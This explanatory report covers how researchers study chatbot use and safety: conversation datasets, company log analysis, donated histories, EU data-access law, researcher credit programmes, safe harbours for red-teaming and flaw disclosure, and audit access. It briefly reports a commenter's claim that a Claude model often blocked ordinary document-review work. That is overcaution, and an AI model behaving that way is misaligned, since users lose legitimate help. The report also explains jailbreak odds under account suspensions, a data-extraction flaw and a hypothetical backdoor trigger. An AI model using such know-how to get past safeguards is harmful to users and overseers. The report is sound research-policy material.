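In the Oxford medical trial, chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but users still failed to name it. Effects on society are even harder to work out from a model's answers, because they depend on who asks, how often, and what people would have done otherwise. Suppose two claimants ask the benefits chatbot about savings and get the same correct reply. One uses it to prepare for a meeting with an adviser, while the other cancels her meeting and so never hears that she could also get help with council tax.

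Records of real conversations can show how many people ask about benefits and how often they come back, but they rarely show what people did after closing the app. Companies hold these records, and few outsiders have them. Wan and colleagues list usage and its effects among the subjects companies disclose least about. Researchers can run a free chatbot and keep the conversations, rely on a company's analysis of its own logs, ask users to donate their histories, or work with a company.

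### A free chatbot in exchange for conversations

In April 2023, Zhao, Ren and colleagues put a chatbot on the website Hugging Face. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and anyone could use it for free if they agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Their paper, *WildChat* (2024), describes a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Automatic filters flagged more than a tenth of users' messages as toxic.

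Anyone can download WildChat and check that figure, which is still unusual for records of chatbot use. But the figure may not apply to ChatGPT. WildChat's conversations came from a free service on Hugging Face that required no account. That probably attracted people who didn't want their name attached to a request, and the service didn't reach the many people who have never heard of Hugging Face.

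A later release of WildChat has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation, while 837, or 0.03%, had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. If the count treats each internet address as a user, it understates how many people returned, because a phone's address changes often. Even so, WildChat is a poor source for studying how someone's habits change over a year. Its users also knew that strangers might read what they typed, which may have made them more careful.

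### What companies find in their own logs

A company can study its ordinary users without recruiting anyone. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information accounted for nearly 80% of messages, computer programming for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

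A language model sorted the ChatGPT messages into categories, and nobody on the team read them. The researchers tested the model by comparing its labels with people's labels on conversations from WildChat. This was a sensible check, but WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's, so the model may make different mistakes on messages from ChatGPT users.

Small categories are the most vulnerable to such mistakes. Suppose 0.2% of conversations are about debt, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of all the others. It will report

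0.2% × 0.9 + 99.8% × 0.01 = 0.18% + 1.00% = 1.18%,

about six times the true share. An outsider who saw only the published figure could not detect the error.

The sample covered consumer accounts. It left out people who said they were under 18 and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, as a lawyer might do to protect clients.

Anthropic built a general tool for this kind of analysis, called Clio, and described it in December 2024. If a benefits office used the same method on its chatbot, the steps would be:

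1. The software takes a random sample of conversations.
2. A language model summarises each one, leaving out names and other identifying details. A long exchange might become "asks whether savings affect housing benefit".
3. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. The software groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
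5. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
6. The software discards groups that come from too few people or conversations.
7. A language model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.
8. The software arranges the groups under broader headings, and only then do staff look at them.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Outsiders could run a similar test, but they can't repeat Anthropic's analysis of real conversations.

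The sixth step protects people with unusual problems by leaving small groups out of the results. Suppose the office samples 100,000 conversations and discards any group with fewer than 100 users. If 60 people say that the chatbot told them to stop claiming, they will probably disappear from the results or end up in a larger group about stopping a claim. The step is therefore reasonable for studying general use but poorly suited to finding rare harm.

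Anthropic uses Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. The first report, in February 2025, covered more than four million conversations. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of use, and people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. People worked with Claude in 57% of conversations, for example by asking it to improve a draft, and handed it the task in 43%.

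Saying that occupations used Claude overstates this evidence. Someone who asks Claude to translate a lease may be a professional translator or a tenant who can't afford to hire one, and the two uses would have opposite effects on translators' work. The balance between working with Claude and handing tasks over to it has also shifted back and forth. According to a report Anthropic published in January 2026, handing tasks over was slightly more common in its August 2025 sample, but working together was more common again by November.

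Anthropic publishes the totals behind its Economic Index, so economists can redo the later calculations but not the sorting of conversations into categories. The index also covers only Anthropic's customers. Programming makes up a far larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's, so a government that planned its training courses from Anthropic's figures alone would probably overestimate demand for programmers' tools.

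### Histories donated by users

Users can get their own chatbot records even when researchers can't. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and pass them on. The donations contained 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

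The researchers recruited through Prolific, which the Oxford team also used, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They paid each donor $5 for the conversations and up to $7 for a survey and other files, for a total of at most $3,600. For comparison, they randomly selected 300 of the 837 WildChat users who had been equally active.

| Average | WildChat's active users | ChatGPT donors |
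|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation (a message and its reply) | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days between first and last use | 333 | 714 |

GPT-4o labelled the conversations. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. Users treated ChatGPT as if it were human in 22.5% of their messages, and ChatGPT presented itself that way in 47.1% of its own, a rate that doubled over the period. These percentages depend a good deal on how the categories are defined. OpenAI's largest category was practical guidance, which could include much of what Karnam and colleagues counted as health.

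The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues link this rise to the release of GPT-4o, but longer conversations could explain part of it. If a user has a 10% chance of following a suggestion on each turn, independent of the other turns, the share is 10% for one-turn conversations and 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, for six-turn conversations. The share of turns on which users followed a suggestion is a safer measure, and it was 18.3% over the whole period.

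Donated conversations have a clear advantage over WildChat's because most took place before the donors had heard of the study. But people may still withhold sensitive conversations when asked to donate. Someone who has spent months discussing a divorce with ChatGPT may refuse $5 for the transcript, or delete those chats first. The donors were also 61% male, half lived in the United States, and only four were 65 or older.

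*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured some of this selection among users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The 237 people who donated their chats were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used the service for longer, told it more about themselves and reported lower well-being. The paper is inconsistent about whether donors used the service more intensively. The researchers estimated each person's chance of donating and used those estimates to adjust the results, which helps only if they measured the things that led people to donate.

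Donated records can also be hard to use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role play unconnected to the user's life. The transcripts don't record how users had set up their characters, so a worrying reply may have come from the company's default settings or from a user's instructions.

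The method is spreading because it is cheap and doesn't need the company's agreement. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the donations that Karnam and colleagues had collected to study what ChatGPT stores about its users for later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) studied health privacy using 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Earlier research had mostly neglected people in these countries. Outside Europe, donors often have no GDPR rights and depend on the export button in ChatGPT's settings, which OpenAI could change.

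### The MIT and OpenAI studies

Donated chats rarely show whether talking to a chatbot made someone lonelier. In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published two linked studies that combined usage records with user surveys.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most likely to be affected.

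The second study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT for four weeks and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), with about 109 people in each combination. To compare text with the engaging voice, the researchers could combine all three kinds of conversation, giving them about 327 people per version and reducing the margin of error from about 0.27 standard deviations to 0.15.

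The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

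People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomised the version and the topic but not the amount of use, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people chose to use it more. It also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every group had one. A group that avoided chatbots for four weeks would have helped with the second question, although this would have been hard to enforce.

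OpenAI staff co-authored both studies, and only the company held the three million conversations, so outsiders could repeat the trial with new volunteers but not the analysis of the logs. Neither study covered children. Still, neither side could easily have done the work alone, since OpenAI had the records and MIT had an ethics board and experience running experiments on people. The work also depended on OpenAI's willingness to study a subject that could embarrass it.

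### Asking for data under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain data that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The law applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot added to the list of these services, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The list had not changed again by 18 October, when Peers (2026) updated a summary of the law in *Digital Services Act*.

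As of December 2026, the law covers one chatbot, but nobody can use it to demand that chatbot's data until January 2027, the European Commission's deadline for OpenAI to comply.

To get data that a company doesn't publish, a researcher has to become a *vetted researcher*. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions:

- The applicant belongs to a research organisation.
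- The applicant is independent of commercial interests.
- The applicant discloses who funds the research.
- The applicant can keep the data secure and confidential.
- The research needs the data requested, for the period requested, and asks for no more than is proportionate.
- The research concerns *systemic risks* in the EU or what companies do to reduce them.
- The applicant will publish the results free of charge.

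Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and mental well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT discourages people from claiming benefits would have to fit one of these, perhaps as discrimination against a protected group. Applicants don't have to live in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

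The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out how a request proceeds:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website to the regulator in her own country or the one where the company is based.
2. Her own regulator, if she chose it, adds an initial assessment and forwards the application.
3. The regulator in the company's country has 80 working days to reject the application or send the company a formal request, though it can extend this period.
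4. The company can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data. It can also ask for mediation, but the regulator makes the decision.
5. The researcher receives the data or works on it in a secure environment that she can't copy it from.

OpenAI's European company is Irish, so Coimisiún na Meán will handle applications about ChatGPT. A team that applied at the beginning of January could wait until late April or early May for a first decision.

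Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, because outsiders can't easily request records they don't know exist. Weller called the existing catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' own experiments on users. For a chatbot, these results could be more valuable than records of conversations, since a company that randomly gives half its users a more talkative version has already run much of a trial.

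Early applicants have had little success. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. Although both are established academics, they failed to prove that they worked for a university because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had written the application like a grant proposal, and concluded that it had needed lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

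National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and some were about AI features. Bruns reported on 16 September that none had been approved. By then, the normal 80 days had passed even for applications made on 19 May, so regulators had presumably rejected the applications, extended the deadline or asked for more detail. The Irish law firm Matheson also found, in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data.

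In one of the first requests, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked Google for data on whether the AI summaries above its search results take readers away from other websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using its access as a vetted researcher, but AlgorithmWatch described only a request, and Bruns's report suggests it was still waiting in September.

The right of other researchers to publicly accessible data is useful for studying social media, but less so for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the advertisements in ChatGPT, which may be the most useful public data for some time.

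It is still unclear whether researchers' rights extend beyond ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. The Commission may revisit the question. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Commission had begun evaluating the law, including which services it covers.

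The law also never defines "data". According to a published summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), companies take the word to mean ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Researchers could use these totals to learn how many people asked ChatGPT about suicide, but they would need the conversations to judge how it replied.

### Privacy, trade secrets and checking results

Protecting users' privacy is a good reason for companies to limit access to conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' privacy policies, notes that people tell chatbots sensitive things with more context than they would give elsewhere. A conversation about an eviction may include details that a search for "eviction" would not, such as the landlord, the rent, an illness and a child's school. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. *Inferential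 Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses donated histories from 1,057 users to examine what can still be inferred about people from anonymised chats. Donors also write about friends and relatives, who never agreed to take part.

Stronger privacy protection usually makes a study harder to check. Anyone can reanalyse WildChat, but only because its users' conversations are public. Karnam and colleagues do not share their donated chats and will delete them within three years of finishing the project, so a critic would have to recruit new donors. Protections can also conflict. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another donation study, the researchers kept no link between donors and their histories, which protected donors if the data leaked but meant that they could not have their histories deleted later.

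Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusal. A competitor could use detailed records to decide which features to copy, and an attacker could use them to learn which requests get past a company's filters. But these risks come from publication, and researchers can study the records in a secure environment without publishing them. Under EU law, commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access, but not an automatic refusal. Bruns notes that social media platforms which called their data too sensitive for researchers also sell it to customers. That criticism is fair, but it is weaker when applied to private chats.

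NTIA recommends vetting researchers, limiting and monitoring what they can see, and using technology that protects privacy. One such technology, *differential privacy*, adds a little random noise to each published total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. If the noise typically shifts a total by about 3 in either direction, a count of 20,000 benefits questions is hardly affected, but a count of 4 could come out as 1 or 7. Differential privacy, like Clio's minimum group size, is therefore well suited to studying common uses but not rare ones.

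A company could also run an outside team's classifier on its own logs and return only the totals. The team would choose the question, and the conversations would stay with the company. To check that the company had run the classifier properly, the team could add a thousand invented conversations with known answers and see whether the totals changed by the right amount. This would work only if the company couldn't recognise the invented conversations, and convincing ones are hard to write because real users make spelling mistakes, change the subject and come back weeks later.

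## Researcher access programmes and the campaign for legal protection

Researchers who only want to prompt a model need much less from its developer than those who want records of its users' conversations. Without a contract, a university researcher can pay for API access, apply for free credits, download a model or ask for publicly funded computing. But many companies' terms forbid some of the tests she may want to run, and a company that notices these tests can close her account.

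### What a researcher can get without a contract

OpenAI and Anthropic sell API access to the public and give some researchers free credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* set out the rules. The main public scheme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which distributes computing time and model credits from public bodies and companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply.

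| | OpenAI | Anthropic | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits, where the API is available | Researchers in countries where Claude is available | Teams at eligible organisations in the United States |
| Subjects | Responsible deployment, risks and societal impact | Safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Research with an AI component, with some areas favoured |
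| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more | Depends on the request |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month | Within three months, or two weeks for a small start-up project |
| Main conditions | Usage policies apply; credits expire after a year | Usage policy applies; no unreleased models | Finish within a year; make the results open |

A study of whether the benefits chatbot puts people off claiming would fit OpenAI's programme, but probably not Anthropic's. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the ones it rejects.

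A grant of $1,000 is plenty for some tests. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give OpenAI's price for GPT-4o as $5 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. If a question takes 100 tokens and the answer 400, each answer costs

100 × $0.000005 + 400 × $0.000015 = $0.0065,

and $1,000 buys about 150,000 answers. Asking one model Full Fact's 22 questions every day for ten weeks would cost about $10.

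Agents are much more expensive to test because they reread their earlier steps as they work. A job that uses 2 million tokens of input and 50,000 of output costs $10.75 at the same prices. A researcher who wanted eight tries at each task, as in τ-bench, could afford only 11 tasks.

NAIRR can pay for larger projects. Michael and Middelkoop give as a good example a request for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to answer a year's queries on a public data website. Larger requests need a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the successful proposals to resources. OpenAI could therefore help decide what a researcher gets if she requests OpenAI credits to look for faults in ChatGPT. Applicants can ask to hide their proposals from companies, but only if all the resources they request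 are government-funded. Government-funded resources are mostly computers.

The scheme is also still fairly small. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for a permanent version. When the pilot began, FedScoop reported that OpenAI would contribute up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impacts. The full amount would cover 62 requests of $16,000.

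Companies have been more generous to scientists who use their models than to those who test them. UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) reports that Anthropic offered up to $20,000 in credits for scientific research in 2025. That is 20 times its usual grant for safety work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the offer to faculty and postdoctoral researchers in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science, so a sociologist studying ChatGPT's effects can't apply. The difference isn't surprising, since Anthropic is more likely to get good publicity from a discovery made with Claude than from a test of it.

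A researcher who downloads a model and runs it on her own computers doesn't depend on an account, and nobody can change the model halfway through her study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason so many outside researchers tested Meta's Llama models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (*red teaming* means attacking a system to find its flaws). But a flaw in Llama is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which far more people use.

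### What can stop a test

Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many common safety tests. The clearest example is *jailbreaking*, getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. These rules hardly affect tests of accuracy, so a researcher can freely ask a chatbot about savings limits. But to find out whether it will write abuse about claimants with foreign names, she has to ask it to.

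Anthropic warns researchers who receive free credits that it will take action if their prompts break its usage policy too often. People who study jailbreaks can instead apply to a programme that pays for reports of jailbreaks. An Anthropic employee can also request an exemption, but only for researchers they already work closely with. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

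Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how many were unfair. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has blocked the user's credit card and email address.

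A company can also end a study by withdrawing the model. In the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse, critics could test their explanation only while OpenAI still offered the versions involved. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and a research grant can take at least that long to arrive. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in October waits for the December review and then another four to six weeks for the credits, which she can spend only on models that are publicly available by then.

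Some models never reach ordinary researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that such restrictions could leave outside safety researchers working with much weaker models than the companies' own staff. The post focuses mainly on researchers who use AI to speed up their work, but the restrictions also affect people who test models, because they can't check Anthropic's claims about a model they can't query.

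According to the post, safeguards on public models will be a smaller obstacle. Several researchers disagreed in the comments. One, a strategy researcher at Forethought, wrote that Claude Fable fairly often blocked work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking through problems.

Lack of access to a restricted model hinders researchers looking for dangerous flaws before a wider release much more than those studying how chatbots affect the public, because the public can't use the model either. Evaluators with contracts do most of the pre-release testing.

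### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues published their paper in March 2024 with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research, and a technical one, which would rule out account suspensions.

American companies could sue a tester under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted work. A company could promise not to sue researchers under either law if they follow its rules for disclosing flaws. That promise would not protect them from prosecution, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose.

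The paper argues that a company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who embarrassed them could not be sure of protection.

The technical part is harder to design, because a company has to tell researchers from other people who send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways:

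- **Review before the research.** Companies let universities, non-profits or NAIRR decide who gets a protected account. Each organisation has its own API keys and is responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.
- **Review after a suspension.** Researchers can appeal, and the company replies by a deadline and gives its reasons. Ideally, outsiders review the decisions.

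The first would be much quicker for a researcher at a large university, but the second would do more for people like Southen, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

The paper's evidence comes from a review of seven companies' policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial safe harbours, and none had a full one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published how they enforced their rules. Google and Inflection gave users some justification for enforcement actions, and OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered some form of appeal. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. According to a post on the website of the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise.

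The case for the technical part is stronger because companies had suspended researchers, whereas the legal part relies more on analogy. The paper's examples include legal threats against computer security researchers and OpenAI's allegation, during a copyright lawsuit, that the *New York Times* had hacked its model. Neither involved an AI company suing an academic for testing a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers still avoid risky subjects because they fear a lawsuit. They gathered these accounts through informal conversations with people who had done safety research, and acknowledge that this left out anyone who had been deterred entirely.

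In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the proposal's authors, took it to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the same review of seven companies, so it does not show whether anything had changed in the intervening year.

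### Whether protection would shelter misuse

Companies forbid jailbreaking to deter people who want to do harm, and they could reasonably object that anyone they caught asking for dangerous instructions would claim to be a researcher.

This objection is weak against the proposed legal protection. Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who obey the law, avoid harming users, respect privacy and report flaws under agreed rules, with stricter rules for the most dangerous flaws. Anyone claiming protection might have to show a court that they had met these conditions. A fraudster who jailbroke a model and sold the method without reporting the flaw would not qualify, and the company could still sue him. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which sets similar rules for security research, excludes extortion.

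The objection is stronger against the technical part, because a court can't undo the harm if someone has already used the model's answer. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of working. If a company suspends accounts after 20 attempts, an attacker has an 18% chance of success (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). With 500 attempts, the chance is more than 99%. The same suspension leaves a researcher with an 82% chance of finding nothing and wrongly concluding that the safeguard works.

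Review by a university would keep out most attackers, although one could steal a researcher's API key. The danger also depends on what the researcher is trying to get the model to do. Someone who used a stolen key to generate a thousand insulting poems about benefit claimants would do little damage. A stolen key that allowed unlimited attempts to get help with a cyberattack would be much more serious, especially now that models are far better at hacking than when the paper came out. Companies could therefore protect tests of bias, misinformation and harmful advice with few conditions, and require closer supervision for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks.

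### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A safe harbour helps researchers find flaws, but they still have to report them to the people who can fix them. In late 2023, researchers discovered that a certain kind of request made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 output fragments of its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), reprinted from *Wired*, says that the researchers worked with OpenAI to make sure the flaw was fixed before they published it.

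That worked well for one company's model. Now suppose that the same request had also made chatbots from three other companies leak personal data. Under the old arrangement, the report might have gone like this:

1. The researchers look for the right contact at each company. One has a form for security flaws, but it isn't clear whether a leak caused by an ordinary prompt counts.
2. They write four different reports, or decide to tell only OpenAI.
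3. OpenAI fixes its model. Another company doesn't reply, and a third suspends their account for breaking its terms.
4. They publish, and anyone who reads the paper can try the request on the chatbots that still have the flaw.

Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, writes that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected. Others post their jailbreaks on social media. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

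In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws, wider disclosure programmes at companies, with a safe harbour, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* adds that developers would also report what they had done about the flaws. With all this in place, the researchers could deal with the leak in four steps:

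1. They fill in one form, which software turns into a standard report.
2. They send it to the shared centre, which passes it to all four companies and to any others whose products may have the same flaw.
3. The companies test their own models and fix them, while the centre keeps track of progress.
4. The researchers publish once the companies have had a reasonable time to act, and none of the four can suspend or sue them for the tests.

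In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can write one report about a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and choose who should receive it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists the possible recipients as developers, government agencies, incident databases, websites that host models, and the university's Software Engineering Institute. The institute already coordinates fixes for ordinary software flaws that affect several companies.

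At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) thought researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

Reporting a flaw more widely makes a leak more likely, because any recipient could disclose it before the others have fixed it. If a report goes to ten organisations and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The centre would therefore have to send the full details only to those who need them. It also couldn't do much for people who had already downloaded a model, since the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

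### Which companies have adopted what

HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, supported the 2025 proposal. In January 2026 it published its own standard, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts the standard agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. These commitments cover only systems the company owns or controls.

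The standard fills a gap in US government policy. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Adoption is voluntary, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the standard. It also doesn't mention account suspensions, so it's unclear whether the "limited exemptions" provide the technical protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

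The table shows what companies had done on their own. The entries for Cohere, Google and Meta describe their policies in March 2024, which may have changed since.

| Company | Protection for outside researchers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbour that includes academic research on model safety; appeals against suspension | Unclear which tests it covers |
| Anthropic | Protection for security research; payments for some jailbreak reports; exemptions for some close collaborators | No exemption for ordinary grant holders |
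| Cohere | Permission to attack its API if researchers disclose flaws properly | No explicit promise not to sue |
| Meta | Protection for security research | Meta alone judged good faith |
| Google | Payments for reports of security flaws | Longpre and colleagues mention a safe harbour in their text but record none in their table |
| IBM | A safe harbour since February 2025, according to IBM (2025) | Written for security research |

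Most of these protections come from computer security, and their rules don't always suit research on how a model behaves. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful attack can prove that, but a researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users has to keep testing after the first bad answer. If it happens once in 1,000 conversations, she needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to measure the rate.

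## The experiment on how much access an audit needs

A safe harbour would let researchers send a model more questions, but they would still see only its answers. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that answers alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much deeper access helps and found that the benefit depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

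### The case against questions alone

The 2024 argument starts from five limits of black-box testing. As mentioned earlier, testers miss rare failures because they can try so few of the possible inputs, and they can't study a filter separately from the model. The paper gives three other limits:

1. Testers' results depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without correcting the underlying fault.
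2. They can't reliably explain why a model gave an answer. Asking the model doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.
3. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to repair it. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may leave the cause in place.

Rare failures are especially hard to find when someone has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Suppose someone has trained the benefits chatbot to tell people they can't claim whenever their message contains a particular string of eight letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the trigger.

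An auditor with white-box access, who can see inside the model, can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which makes the search for failures much faster. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by using this method on a downloadable model and then trying the same inputs on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

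Internal values can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to pander to its users, for example by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen. An auditor with more access could check whether the model's internal values differ with the user's stated politics. If they don't, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to those politics.

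This argument shows convincingly that deeper access allows more kinds of tests, but it doesn't show how much more auditors would find. Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of a large model's internals as an open challenge. Companies had no better evidence for the opposite view. In 2021, for example, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, but gave no evidence for this.

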